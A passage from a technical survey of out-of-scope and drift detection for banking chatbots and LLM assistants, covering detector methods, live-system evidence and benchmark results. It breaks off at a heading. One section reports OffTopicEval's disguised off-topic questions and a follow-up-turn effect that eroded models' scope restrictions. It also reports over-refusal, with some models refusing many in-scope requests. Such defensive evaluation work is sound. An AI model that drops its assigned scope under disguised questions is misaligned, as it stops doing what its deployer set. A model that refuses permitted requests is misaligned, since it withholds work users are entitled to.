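$$d_j^2(x)=\Big(\sum_t a_t\,w_j^{\top}z_t-m_j\Big)^2,\qquad a_t=\frac{\exp(\beta\,w_j^{\top}z_t)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\beta\,w_j^{\top}z_{t'})}$$

Here $z_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, and $m_j$ is the same weighted average over all the tokens in the training texts. For example, with $w=(1,1)$ and $\beta=1$, the two tokens of a familiar text lie at 2 and −2 along $w$ and get weights of 0.98 and 0.02, so their weighted average is 1.93. The training texts have the same average, so the distance is zero. Both tokens of an unfamiliar text lie at 0, so its squared distance is 3.7. With $\beta=0$ every token counts equally, and with enough directions the method becomes ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

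The method learns directions that keep familiar texts close to $m_j$. A second term in the loss stops the directions from shrinking to zero, which would make every distance small. The method doesn't need outliers for training, but can use them if they are available.

Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on models that generate text. For a model that summarises BBC news articles, they used four other datasets as the unfamiliar input. Reddit posts and chat dialogues were already easy to detect with Mahalanobis distance, which had an FPR95 of 2.4% and 0.2% respectively. Articles from CNN and the Daily Mail were harder, with an FPR95 of 92.2% for Mahalanobis distance, 74.2% for the best earlier method and 12.9% for AP-OOD. Averaged over the four datasets, FPR95 was 27.8% for the best earlier method and 4.7% for AP-OOD.

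On English-to-French translation, the improvement was much smaller, from 77.1% to 70.4%. These figures are averages over eight unfamiliar datasets. Results ranged from fairly good on software texts to about as poor as random guessing on a set of news sentences, of which AP-OOD accepted 94% or more. Those sentences come from the same series of translation benchmarks as the training data, so there may be little difference to detect.

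None of these tests involves intents. A request to a bank has perhaps ten tokens, while a news article has hundreds, so averaging over the request's tokens loses less information, and AP-OOD may improve on it less.

### Larger models

When Arora and colleagues replaced RoBERTa-base with RoBERTa-large, which has about three times as many parameters, confidence separated Yelp from IMDB much better than before, and nearly as well as perplexity. They suspect that the larger classifier also represents some background features. The performance of confidence on the withheld news categories hardly changed.

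Chen and colleagues got the opposite result with distances. Before fine-tuning, the larger model's average FPR95 on background shift was 58.7%, compared with 29.9% for the smaller one. On semantic shift it was 83.6%, compared with 70.7%. After fine-tuning, the two models were within about two points of each other.

The studies used different scores, so both results can be right. Chen and colleagues' comparison also relies on the embedding of one special token that stands for the whole text. Averaging the smaller model's token embeddings from its first and last layers instead lowered its FPR95 on semantic shift from 70.7% to 47.5%, and a different embedding might have helped the larger model too. BERT-base, which is about the same size as RoBERTa-base but was pretrained on less varied text, had an FPR95 of 60.6% on background shift, so the pretraining data may matter at least as much as size.

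On the easiest pairs of datasets, smaller models already score near the maximum, so far larger models cannot show an advantage. With 20 Newsgroups and film-review sentences as the pair, the likelihood ratio from Llama 2 could only match distances from RoBERTa-base.

### Recognising the dataset

These detectors may recognise a dataset by its length, format or topic rather than by how unfamiliar it is. Length is the easiest of the three to check. Arora and colleagues scored texts by their total log-probability, without averaging over tokens, using a model tuned on IMDB. Nearly every SST-2 extract scored as more familiar than the IMDB reviews, probably because the extracts are much shorter.

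Distances from pretrained models may also be affected by text length. Chen and colleagues used 20 Newsgroups and SST-2 as familiar data, testing each against six foreign datasets, most of which were the same for both. The pretrained model's average FPR95 was 0.01% for 20 Newsgroups and 35.8% for SST-2. Posts in 20 Newsgroups average 289 tokens, while all six of its foreign datasets average fewer than 50. SST-2 extracts average 19, close to the average for most of its foreign datasets. The SST-2 result is the main disagreement with Uppaal and colleagues, whose title calls pretrained models "near perfect" at detecting a change of domain. All but one of their tests with foreign data used 20 Newsgroups, and the other paired long IMDB reviews with short SST-2 extracts.

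Length can't be the only explanation, though. IMDB reviews average 230 tokens, not far from the 289 of 20 Newsgroups, and the pretrained model missed only 1.2% of them. Arora and colleagues also controlled for length in an experiment that used SST-2 extracts for both the familiar and unfamiliar groups. They added between 25 and 200 words of unrelated text to each extract, from Wikipedia for the familiar group and from online comments for the unfamiliar one. Perplexity separated the two groups better as the added text grew longer.

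Differences in vocabulary are harder to rule out as an explanation for high scores. Arora and colleagues trained a word-based classifier on examples from both datasets in each pair, and it separated all 12 background-shift pairs with an AUROC of at least 96.7%. On the withheld news categories it reached only 72.0%, less than RoBERTa's confidence achieved without seeing any unfamiliar examples. A detector could therefore score very well on foreign datasets by responding to words such as "film" and "plot", and that score would not show whether it could detect other kinds of unfamiliar input.

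If OOD means "from a different source", then topic, length and style are legitimate evidence of the source, so the objection doesn't show that the detectors are wrong. The problem is what people infer from the score. A detector that relies on length could accept the soup question, which is as short as any banking request, and flag a customer who takes 200 words to explain how their card was stolen. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that, for their own method, it's unclear how well results on particular datasets indicate a general ability to detect unfamiliar input, since most plausible inputs remain untested.

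Researchers could easily measure much of the problem by reporting the AUROC of a score based only on token count next to each detector's results. If length alone separates SST-2 from IMDB almost perfectly, a detector's near-zero FPR95 on that pair is weak evidence that it detects anything beyond length.

#### When recognising the dataset is enough

Detecting a change of source is useful when the change itself makes the system fail. Hofmann and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a summariser trained on BBC articles often produces "All images are copyrighted" when given one from CNN. A detector that can tell the publishers apart would stop many of these errors, even though both publish ordinary news that a reader might see no reason to reject. The case for flagging is similar but weaker for the classifier whose accuracy fell from 90.1% on SNLI to 67.5% on RTE.

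A pretrained model is also useful against input that reaches a system by accident. For example, a fault might send a bank's incoming emails to its chat assistant, or a customer might paste in an entire contract. The model could probably detect most such texts without any examples of them, and a developer could run it beside a fine-tuned detector by adding one pass per message. It would help very little with mortgage questions, which arrive in the same chat window as the requests that the bank supports and are similar in length and wording.

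## Evidence from live systems as user input drifts

In the tests described so far, researchers decided in advance which inputs were familiar and which weren't. A deployed system has no such fixed division, because customers keep changing what they ask for and how they ask for it. This change, known as *drift*, can introduce requests that a detector should catch. It can also make familiar messages differ from the ones the developer used to set the threshold.

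### Four kinds of drift

In *High-quality Conversational Systems* (2022), Ackerman, Anaby-Tavor and colleagues describe IBM's methods for maintaining chatbots. They say drift includes new topics, new ways of raising old topics and changes in how often each topic comes up. A change in who uses the system can cause all of these at once, so it deserves separate treatment.

A detector should flag new requests, and Covid-19 produced many of them. *Theory and Practice of Quality Assurance for Machine Learning Systems* (2022) describes how people first asked chatbots about the pandemic itself, then about restrictions once governments had published them. A detector is more likely to miss a new request that closely resembles a supported one. For example, a bank's detector might flag "Do you offer payment holidays" but accept "Freeze my loan payments until I'm back at work", because "freeze" usually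 signals a request to freeze an account.

Users may also adopt *new wording for old requests*. For example, if a rival's app has a "pause card" button, a bank's customers may start asking to pause their cards. The bank already supports this request, so the detector should ideally accept it, but it may flag the unfamiliar phrase. The flag is still useful if the classifier would have chosen the wrong intent.

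*A changed user population* can affect almost every message. Suppose the bank opens its chat to business customers, who write longer messages and use more accounting terms. Lang and colleagues classify sub-population changes like this as background shift, so the detector should ideally accept a business customer's balance question, though it may well flag the message. It should flag requests that only businesses make, such as setting up payroll.

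*A changed mix of familiar requests* contains no new kind of message for a detector to flag. After a data breach, freeze requests might rise from 5% of the bank's messages to 30%, but each would still be an ordinary freeze request, so a detector that scores messages one at a time would usually accept it. The overall flag rate can still change if the detector flags some kinds of request more often than others. If it flags 2% of freeze requests and 8% of transfer requests, an equal mix of the two gives a flag rate of 5%, while a mix with 80% transfers gives 6.8%.

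### How drift spoils a threshold

In the earlier example, scores for familiar messages were normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a threshold of −1.64 flagged 5% of the messages. If new wording lowers these scores by one standard deviation, the same threshold flags 26%. Among 9,500 supported messages, false alarms would rise from 475 to about 2,470.

The bank could lower the threshold by one standard deviation to get back to 5%, but the detector would then accept 25% of unfamiliar messages instead of 12%, based on the unfamiliar scores from the same example (mean −4, standard deviation 2). Ackerman and colleagues similarly point out that adjusting a chatbot's confidence settings relieves the symptoms of drift without addressing the cause. Retraining on the new wording may raise the familiar scores again and avoid the trade-off.

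Drift can also make a detector worse while reducing the number of flags. Suppose the threshold and the scores of familiar messages stay as they were, but unfamiliar messages come to resemble supported ones more closely, so their mean score rises from −4 to −2. The detector now accepts 43% of them instead of 12%. If 500 of 10,000 messages are unfamiliar, total flags fall from about 915 to 760, and an operator who watched only the flag rate might think the detector had improved.

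*Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (Qian, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes an IBM platform with more than 10,000 business customers and over 100,000 models in production. Only a small fraction of the platform's chatbot designers try to tune its default threshold of 0.2.

Studies of other tasks give some evidence of how quickly user text changes. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) followed a classifier that predicts which Stack Exchange questions will attract engagement. Without retraining, its weekly AUROC declined gradually over a year, while retraining every quarter produced clear jumps. *No Time Like the Present* (2022) cites a study that found a faster decline, in which a BERT model for detecting abusive language lost 0.227 F1 points within six months. These studies measured classifiers' accuracy, so they don't show how quickly a detection threshold goes out of date.

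### What customers sent to live chatbots

*HINT3* is the best-known public collection of live chatbot messages. Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2020) built it from three chatbots run by clients of their company, Haptik. Experts wrote the training examples after studying earlier customer queries. The test messages are the first messages that real users sent over a 15-day period.

The researchers tested a BERT classifier and four commercial or open-source platforms, including Haptik's own. The last column gives their accuracy range on supported requests at a threshold of 0.1, which is low enough to reject very little.

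| Chatbot | Intents | Training examples | Supported test messages | Out-of-scope test messages | Out-of-scope share | Accuracy on supported messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFMattress, mattresses | 21 | 328 | 231 | 166 | 42% | 59.3–73.5% |
| Curekart, fitness supplements | 28 | 600 | 452 | 539 | 54% | 72.5–84.0% |
| Powerplay11, online gaming | 59 | 471 | 275 | 708 | 72% | 48.0–66.5% |

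Classifiers usually get more than 90% of supported requests right on CLINC150. They had much less training data here, and customers also used slang and made spelling mistakes, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from realistic wording.

When out-of-scope messages were included, the best overall accuracy on each dataset was only in the low seventies. A system that flagged every message as out of scope would have scored 72% on Powerplay11. Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues also report the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which such a system would score 0. The best values ranged from about 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 is perfect.

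Two customer messages to the mattress company show drift causing a confident-looking mistake: "How will u deliver with this LockDown in place ?" and "Covid19 how can you deliver". All four platforms chose the intent for checking whether the company delivers to a particular postcode, because the messages share words such as "deliver" with that intent's training examples. HINT3 has no comparable sample from before the pandemic, so it can't show how much performance changed.

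The out-of-scope shares warrant caution too. Annotators agreed on only 73% to 80% of the labels before experts settled the conflicts. They also marked messages in non-Latin scripts or a mixture of languages as out-of-scope, even if the chatbot supported the request.

#### Later studies from industry

*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses 6,492 messages from a deployed system that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day. When a small classifier's prediction is uncertain, the method sends the message to a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which chooses one of the classifier's top three intents or marks the message as out-of-scope.

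When every message went to the language model, it caught 40% of the out-of-scope messages without fine-tuning and 70% with it. In both cases, only about 51% of the messages it flagged were out-of-scope. The fine-tuned version handled 85.6% of supported requests correctly. If false alarms count as errors on supported requests, these figures imply that no more than about 18% of the messages were out-of-scope, far below HINT3's shares. A bank therefore can't estimate its own share of out-of-scope messages from another company's chatbot.

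The method combined a trained classifier with a fine-tuned language model, but still had difficulty with the live messages in HINT3. At the routing level that gave the best average F1, it caught 84% of out-of-scope messages and correctly classified 76% of supported messages for SOFMattress. The corresponding figures were 74% and 83% for Curekart, and 75% and 56% for Powerplay11.

A change in the user population can be even harder for models to handle. In *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024) took training examples from an Amazon shopping assistant and tested several models on other queries to the assistant and on questions from a Q&A forum. Both test sets used the same 13 intents.

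| Model | Out-of-scope queries caught, assistant | Out-of-scope queries caught, forum |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 54 of 91 | 2 of 56 |
| Mistral Large | 56 of 91 | 15 of 56 |
| Fine-tuned sentence encoder, with altered training sentences as outliers | 14 of 91 | 0 of 56 |

The forum questions stand in for new users rather than recording a change in an assistant's actual users. The out-of-scope questions may also have been harder, so the results don't isolate the effect of the change in users. Still, a developer who tested only on the assistant's queries would have badly overestimated how many out-of-scope forum questions these models could detect.

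### Detecting a change in the stream

An operator can look for drift in a whole stream of messages even when no single message is clearly unfamiliar. The simplest method is to watch the flag rate. If a detector normally flags 5% of messages, an operator expects 50 flags in 1,000 messages, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05\times0.95}{1000}}\approx0.0069$$

A rise to 80 flags, or 8%, is 4.4 standard errors above the usual rate, which would very rarely happen by chance alone. But the operator can't tell which 30 flags are extra. The evidence also arrives after customers have sent their messages, so a stream monitor can't replace a detector that decides whether to answer each message.

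This calculation assumes that the operator knows the usual rate from a long record. If the 5% comes from another sample of 1,000 messages, the difference is about 2.7 standard errors. It also assumes that the messages are independent. Repeated templates make up 39% of WildChat-4.8M, a collection of chatbot conversations analysed in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), and the top ten templates account for over 15%. Thirty extra flags from one automated script would be much weaker evidence of a general change than thirty from different customers. Frequent checks also produce false alarms, about eight a year if the operator checks daily with an alarm set at two standard errors above normal.

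#### Comparing batches

The flag rate discards most of the information in a model's output. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) instead tested whether two batches of inputs came from the same distribution. They first reduced each input to a few numbers. The probabilities that an ordinary classifier gave to the known classes worked best.

For each class, they then compared the two batches with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between their cumulative distributions:

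$$Z=\sup_z |F_p(z)-F_q(z)|$$

If 60% of the bank's earlier messages had a freeze probability below 0.1, but only 45% of this week's do, the gap at that point is 0.15. Testing more classes raises the chance of a false alarm, so the researchers divided the significance level by the number of classes. With ten classes and an overall level of 5%, the test detected a shift only if the difference for at least one class was significant at the 0.5% level.

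The experiments used image datasets with changes such as added noise, rotation and the removal of examples from one class. The table shows how often the method detected a change.

| Change | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of images affected | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% of images affected | 53% | 72% | 85% |
| Some or all of one class removed | 7% | 40% | 70% |

A changed mix of images was difficult to detect even with 1,000 images, and changes to only 10% of the images were not much easier to detect. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection might work better in the 10% case. Stream tests and message-level detectors can therefore complement each other, with stream tests most useful for changes that affect many messages slightly.

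A detected change may also be harmless. In one test, the new images showed familiar objects from different angles and clearly differed from the old ones, but the classifier was just as accurate. To check for harm, the researchers trained a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, then labelled the inputs it most confidently identified as new. If the original classifier gets those inputs wrong, the operator has reason to worry. A bank could do this by labelling a few dozen or a few hundred messages instead of its whole stream.

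#### A test on short requests

In *Reliable and Interpretable Drift Detection in Streams of Short Texts*, Rabinovich and colleagues (2023) looked for drift in streams of requests to dialogue systems by searching for a *change point*, where the statistical pattern of the stream changes. Their framework doesn't depend on a particular classifier, and it helps operators interpret what has changed, which they consider a fundamental step towards effective retraining.

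A small change in user input can be hard to detect by simply counting flags. Suppose new kinds of requests make up 2% of the bank's messages, and the detector flags 5% of familiar messages and 75% of new ones. The overall flag rate then rises only from 5% to 6.4%. With 1,000 messages, that is about two standard errors above normal, and the bank would need nearly 4,000 messages to reach four.

The researchers report that their framework has worked in several customer deployments, but their published evaluation uses simulated requests. They can count missed changes and false alarms in a simulation because they know when the new requests begin. However, the simulation may leave out events that complicate a live stream of requests, such as a software fault on the same day as a product launch.

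### What operators do with flags

A flagged message may first go to a human agent, whose answer helps an operator work out what the customer wanted. The operator can then label the message and decide whether it is a one-off, a new phrasing of an existing intent or part of a larger group. Grouping similar flagged messages first lets the operator review clusters instead of reading every message.

The right response depends on the cause. If customers have started asking to "pause" a card, the operator can add examples to the freeze intent. If they keep asking about payroll, the bank may add an intent, provided it can offer the service. Ackerman and colleagues also suggest merging, splitting or archiving intents, and estimating how each change would affect the classifier before adopting it. Some changes need no retraining. Qian and colleagues explain that on IBM's platform, a designer can list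 a new product name as a synonym for an existing one, so the classifier handles both the same way.

Operators can retrain on a fixed schedule or wait until they measure enough drift. Madaan, Manjunatha and colleagues (2022) propose the second approach in *DetAIL*. Waiting avoids unnecessary retraining, but it works only if the measurement detects the kinds of drift that matter. Some drift is also temporary, so retraining for every brief surge in questions could leave a chatbot with intents that nobody uses a month later.

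After retraining, the operator has to reset the threshold, because the new model may score every message differently from the old one. Recent unlabelled messages are a poor basis for setting it. If 10% of them are unfamiliar, a threshold that flags the lowest 5% of all scores will miss at least half of the unfamiliar ones. The operator needs a recent sample that people have labelled.

#### Errors that never reach the review queue

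An operator who labels only flagged messages won't see the classifier's confident mistakes. For example, 200 customers might ask about a new savings product. The detector flags 120 of their messages, but the other 80 contain the word "transfer", so the classifier confidently treats them as transfer requests. The operator then creates a savings intent with no examples containing "transfer". Retraining may not correct the mistake, but the problem will seem solved because fewer messages are flagged.

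Zaera and colleagues measured a similar blind spot. At their most conservative setting, about 30% of Curekart's out-of-scope messages and 60% of its supported messages that were wrongly labelled never reached the language model for a second check. Sending the model more messages cut these shares to about 4% and 12% but required more computation.

A bank can look for these errors by labelling a random sample of accepted messages as well as the flagged ones. In the earlier example, it accepted 9,025 messages, of which 125 were unsupported. A random sample of 500 would contain about seven unsupported messages, which is enough to reveal the problem but not to measure it precisely. The sample could easily contain three or 12 by chance, giving estimates of 54 or 217 missed messages in total.

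### What live records leave out

Labeling a representative sample of live messages can show which unsupported requests people make and how often. A full count of missed cases requires labeling every accepted message, which soon becomes impractical. For example, Vigil, a support agent described in *Help Without Being Asked* (2026), processed more than 2.3 million messages in about ten months on a cloud platform.

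Business measures don't reliably show how well a detector works in a live system. Qian and colleagues say that companies judge chatbots by *containment*, the share of conversations in which poor quality doesn't lead the chatbot to hand over to a person. A customer who gets a wrong answer and gives up may count as contained, so a detector that misses more unsupported requests could raise this figure. Ackerman and colleagues count abandoned conversations as failures, but an operator still has to work out whether the customer left because they were annoyed or because they had the answer they needed.

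The cause of a change is also rarely clear from the records. If the flag rate rises after the bank launches a new card, the reason might be questions about the card, a different group of customers, or a fault in the updated app that cuts messages short. To separate these explanations, the bank could compare customers who have the new app with those who don't, or replay the same messages through the old and new versions.

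There is little public evidence on drift in deployed intent systems. HINT3 covers 15 days, and Zaera and colleagues kept their company's messages private. Neither study follows one chatbot's accepted and flagged messages through a period of change. A bank would need such a record to judge how long its own threshold is likely to last.

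## Tests of large language model assistants given a limited scope

A bank can also replace the intent classifier with a general large language model that follows written instructions. The model needs few or no labelled messages, so there may be no task training data to compare a new message against. Its pretraining text probably covers soup, mortgages and payroll as well as bank accounts, so very few customer messages will be on topics missing from that text. The task is then to decide whether a request falls within the developer's stated scope.

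A language model also makes different mistakes. It will probably answer the soup question instead of locking the customer's account, which is less harmful but isn't what the bank is paying for. The model should also cope better with new wording, such as requests to "pause" a card. But general knowledge of language isn't enough to determine that this assistant handles card freezes and not mortgage applications.

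A developer can state the scope as a list of intents or a description of the assistant's role, or add a separate detector that uses the model's internal states. Most of the models tested below came out between 2023 and 2025 and have successors, so their error rates may not apply to a model a bank would choose today.

### Prompts that list the intents

*Beyond the Known* (2024) tested ChatGPT with a prompt that listed the supported intents with examples and told it to reply with the matching intent or "unknown". In *Navigating the Unknown*, Sali and Toraman (2025) note that ChatGPT struggled in earlier work when the list was long or the intents were finely divided. They repeated this kind of test with newer models, mainly GPT-4o from 2024.

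They used six datasets and withheld half of the intents in each. Three datasets were public, including CLINC150 and Banking77, and three came from real banking, insurance and telecoms applications. They gave GPT-4o each intent as a "tool" it could call, plus a tool named "fallback" for everything else.

Sali and Toraman also built a hybrid in which a small classifier picks the most likely intent and GPT-4o then accepts or rejects that choice using examples of the intent. They wrote a neutral prompt for this step, a sceptical one that favours rejection, and a contrastive one that adds examples from the classifier's second and third choices.

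Each cell below gives the F1 on supported requests, followed by the share of unsupported requests caught, both as percentages. When used alone, the small classifier flags a message as unsupported if its top probability for that message is below 0.9.

| Method | Banking77 | CLINC150 | Real banking data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier alone | 92.7 / 42.5 | 95.9 / 56.0 | 74.7 / 81.7 |
| GPT-4o, intent names only | 77.2 / 66.0 | 88.5 / 82.9 | 72.9 / 84.9 |
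| GPT-4o, 10 examples per intent | 90.6 / 54.9 | 94.8 / 87.1 | 90.0 / 84.3 |
| GPT-4o, 45 examples per intent | 90.7 / 53.9 | 95.7 / 85.6 | 90.2 / 84.5 |
| Hybrid, neutral prompt | 93.0 / 62.7 | 95.8 / 96.8 | 87.3 / 84.6 |
| Hybrid, sceptical prompt | 89.7 / 84.0 | 90.5 / 99.4 | 81.4 / 94.0 |
| Hybrid, contrastive prompt | 93.3 / 70.7 | 95.5 / 96.4 | 87.7 / 89.6 |

Given ten examples per intent, GPT-4o caught 55% of the withheld requests in Banking77, the hardest of these tests. LaCL, which uses the much smaller BERT-base, caught 64% on its own half of Banking77 while accepting 95% of known messages. The comparison is rough because the two studies withheld different intents and measured false alarms differently. On half of CLINC150, GPT-4o caught 87% and LaCL caught 73%. CLINC150's intents are mostly distinct everyday requests, which a general model can tell apart from their names. Banking77's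 intents are more alike, and knowing a lot about banking doesn't show which of two similar requests the developer meant to support.

Giving GPT-4o ten examples of each intent made it worse at detecting the withheld Banking77 requests, although it became much better at classifying supported ones. Perhaps the varied phrasings made each intent seem broad enough to include similar intents.

Changing the prompt's wording had much the same effect as moving a threshold. On Banking77, the sceptical version of the hybrid caught 21 points more of the unsupported requests than the neutral one, but lost about three points of F1 on supported requests. *Prompting for the Unknown* also found that the prompting strategy affected the precision of flags. However, a developer can't set a prompt to flag exactly 5% of supported messages, and has to test each new wording to learn its effect.

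The hybrid also takes less compute to run than the longest prompts. With 75 known intents and 45 examples of each, a prompt contains 3,375 examples, or about 34,000 tokens at ten tokens per example. The hybrid's neutral prompt contains at most 45 examples, or about 450 tokens, plus its instructions. The hybrid brought Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B close to GPT-4o, which had been clearly ahead when the models chose from the full list of intents by name.

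### Shorter lists and fewer calls

The hybrid still calls the large model for every message. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar, 2025) describes a system that calls the large model only when a small model's prediction is uncertain, and then gives it a shortened list of intents.

One system uses five copies of BERT, each fine-tuned on ten examples per intent. If the copies give clearly different probabilities, the system sends the utterance to a large language model. The prompt lists only BERT's most likely intents, starting with the most probable and stopping once their probabilities sum to at least 85%. For example, if BERT assigns a probability of 60% to a request for directions and 30% to a request for an appointment, the large model chooses among those two intents and "out of scope".

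One test used 29 conversations in which several people talked to a hospital's receptionist robot, which had eight intents. Shortening the list roughly halved its length and raised the out-of-scope F1 for all three large models. The published percentages fit a test of 160 utterances, 27 of them out-of-scope, and from them one can work out most of the counts:

| Large model | Caught, full list | False alarms, full list | Caught, short list | False alarms, short list |
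|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8×7B | 2 | 1 | 15 | 32 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0 | Unknown | 2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B, distilled | 6 | 3 | 9 | 4 |

DeepSeek-R1 improved slightly, catching three more out-of-scope utterances but raising one more false alarm. Mixtral's F1 rose most, from 13% to 41%, because the model went from rejecting almost no utterances to rejecting nearly a third of them. BERT alone caught 23 of the 27 out-of-scope utterances but raised 63 false alarms, which gave it the same F1 as Mixtral with the short list.

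The benefit didn't carry over reliably to a second dataset of television dialogue labeled with 30 intents. The out-of-scope F1 rose from 28.5% to 29.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and fell from 8.7% to 7.4% for Llama 3. Many of those intents overlap, and even people scored only 62.8%. Sali and Toraman also got mixed results when they showed GPT-4o only the five intents most similar to the message. On all six datasets, it caught fewer unsupported requests when given only the intent names, but more when also given examples.

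The time saving is clearer. On the hospital conversations, calling the large model only for uncertain cases, with a short list, cut the average time per utterance from 1.9 to 1.1 seconds for Mixtral and from 4.0 to 2.2 seconds for Llama 3.

#### Teaching the large model to reject

Zaera and colleagues' routing method, also from 2025 and tested on live messages, adds fine-tuning. It measures uncertainty by how poorly a set of typical training embeddings can reconstruct a new message's embedding.

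The large model, Llama 3.1 8B, learns to reject messages without any real out-of-scope examples. Each training message appears twice, once with the classifier's top three intents and the correct label, and once with three wrong intents and the label "out of scope". For example, the bank could pair "freeze my card" with balance, transfer and payroll and label it "out of scope". This teaches the model that a message is out of scope if it matches none of the intents offered, a rule that doesn't depend on what unsupported messages will be about.

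Without this training, using the large model more made the system worse. The table gives F1 on messages from the company's own deployed system.

| Messages sent to Llama 3.1 8B | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest | 0.831 | 0.852 |
| Moderate | 0.826 | 0.857 |
| Most | 0.790 | 0.853 |
| All | 0.748 | 0.850 |

With fine-tuning, sending every message was no better than sending a moderate share. On HINT3, the fine-tuned system's best average F1 was 0.761. Mistral Large, a 2024 model with 123 billion parameters, scored 0.738 in an earlier study. A small model trained for the task can therefore compete with a much larger one that is only given instructions.

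### Prompts that describe a role

Many assistants have only a system prompt that describes their job, with no list of intents. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote such prompts for 21 assistants, including ones for a bank, medical appointments and a personnel department. Each prompt gives the assistant's role, what it may and may not do, a fallback reply, and some examples.

For each role, ChatGPT-5 wrote 50 relevant questions, and three annotators had to agree that each question was in scope. The plainly off-topic questions were 3,351 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. For a harder test, a language model reworded these to look relevant to the assistant's role without changing the correct answer. Lei and colleagues ran all the tests in English, Chinese and Hindi on 20 open-weight models, and also tested six closed models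 in English.

Their combined score is the harmonic mean of two rates: the share of relevant questions that a model accepts, and the average of its refusal rates on plain and reworded questions. In English, Qwen-3 235B accepted 99.05% of relevant questions and refused 99.32% of the plain off-topic ones but only 28.70% of the reworded ones:

$$\frac{99.32+28.70}{2}=64.01,\qquad \frac{2\times 99.05\times 64.01}{99.05+64.01}=77.77$$

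The averaging makes this score generous. A model that accepted every relevant question, refused every plain off-topic one and fell for every reworded one would still get 66.7, so the separate rates are more informative. These are the English results for some of the larger models and all the closed ones:

| Model | Relevant, accepted | Plain off-topic, refused | Reworded, refused | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
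| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% | 73.3 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% | 79.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% | 77.1 |
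| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.1 |

The leading closed models of 2025 did much better than most open ones. Lei and colleagues name Mistral 24B as the best open model, but it refused more than a quarter of the questions it was supposed to answer. In their own results, Qwen-3 30B did better, scoring 88.6 when it reasoned step by step before replying. They conclude that reasoning makes models easier to fool, which fits five of the seven Qwen-3 models they tested with and without reasoning. The other two, the 30B and 4B versions, improved by more than 20 points when they reasoned.

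Refusal rates also varied by language. Qwen-3 235B refused 39.6% of the reworded questions in Chinese and 61.6% in Hindi. Both sets were translated from English, which may have made the disguise less convincing.

The benchmark tests how an assistant handles obvious off-topic questions and hostile ones, but neither kind closely resembles what a bank's customers are likely to send. The obvious ones are exam questions with four answer options, which are far OOD. The hostile ones disguise such a question as a banking query, which few honest customers would do. The mortgage question falls between the two kinds, and a model could do well on both tests and still answer it.

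Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant has lost control if it answers a forbidden but harmless question, and they treat this as a warning of more serious failures. The link is plausible, but they did not test it. For example, a bank's assistant that helps a customer with a chemistry question might still refuse to reveal someone else's account balance.

#### After the first mistake

An assistant that had accepted one off-topic question was more likely to accept another. Lei and colleagues gave the personnel assistant a reworded off-topic question that it was known to accept, then asked another off-topic question in the same conversation. Llama-3.3 70B's refusal rate fell from 68.9% to 2.8% for reworded questions and from 99.6% to 53.0% for plain ones. Checking each message separately would avoid this weakness, but the check would lack the context often needed to interpret short follow-up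 messages.

#### Pointing back to the scope

A developer can add a reminder after each user message that tells the model to return to the system prompt before it responds. The reminder greatly changed some models' behaviour:

| Model | Relevant, accepted: before | After | Reworded, refused: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 98.3% | 4.2% | 85.4% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 84.6% | 86.2% | 24.0% | 96.8% |
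| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.2% | 63.4% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 56.6% | 37.3% | 93.8% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 73.7% | 37.1% | 18.2% | 69.3% |

The reminder was an easy and almost complete fix for Llama-3.3, which suggests that the model could already recognise the scope but gave it too little weight. For the last two models, the reminder mainly increased refusals of every kind. Mistral 24B performed well with it in English, but in Hindi its acceptance of relevant questions fell from 66.6% to 18.6%. A developer would have to test the reminder again for each model and language.

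In a second technique, the model restates the user's question in its simplest form before responding. This raised Llama-3.3's combined score from 53.9 to 77.3, while the reminder raised it to 95.0. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 81.9% of relevant questions with this technique, more than with the reminder.

### A detector that reads internal states

Unlike a prompt, a separate detector can offer control over false alarms. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that uses a language model's embeddings before the model generates a reply, without changing the model.

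#### What it probes

The developer collects supported requests and some examples of unsupported ones, then runs them all through the model. At each layer $\ell$, SCOPE takes the embedding of the last token, $z_\ell(x)$, and trains a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that turns the embedding into a number between 0 and 1:

$$S_\ell(x)=\sigma\left(w_\ell^{\top}z_\ell(x)+b_\ell\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and the weights $w_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ come from training. A high score means the request looks unsupported, which is the reverse of the usual convention. SCOPE then keeps only the layer whose probe best separates supported requests from a second batch of unsupported examples, whereas a layer ensemble would use every layer.

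#### What it guarantees

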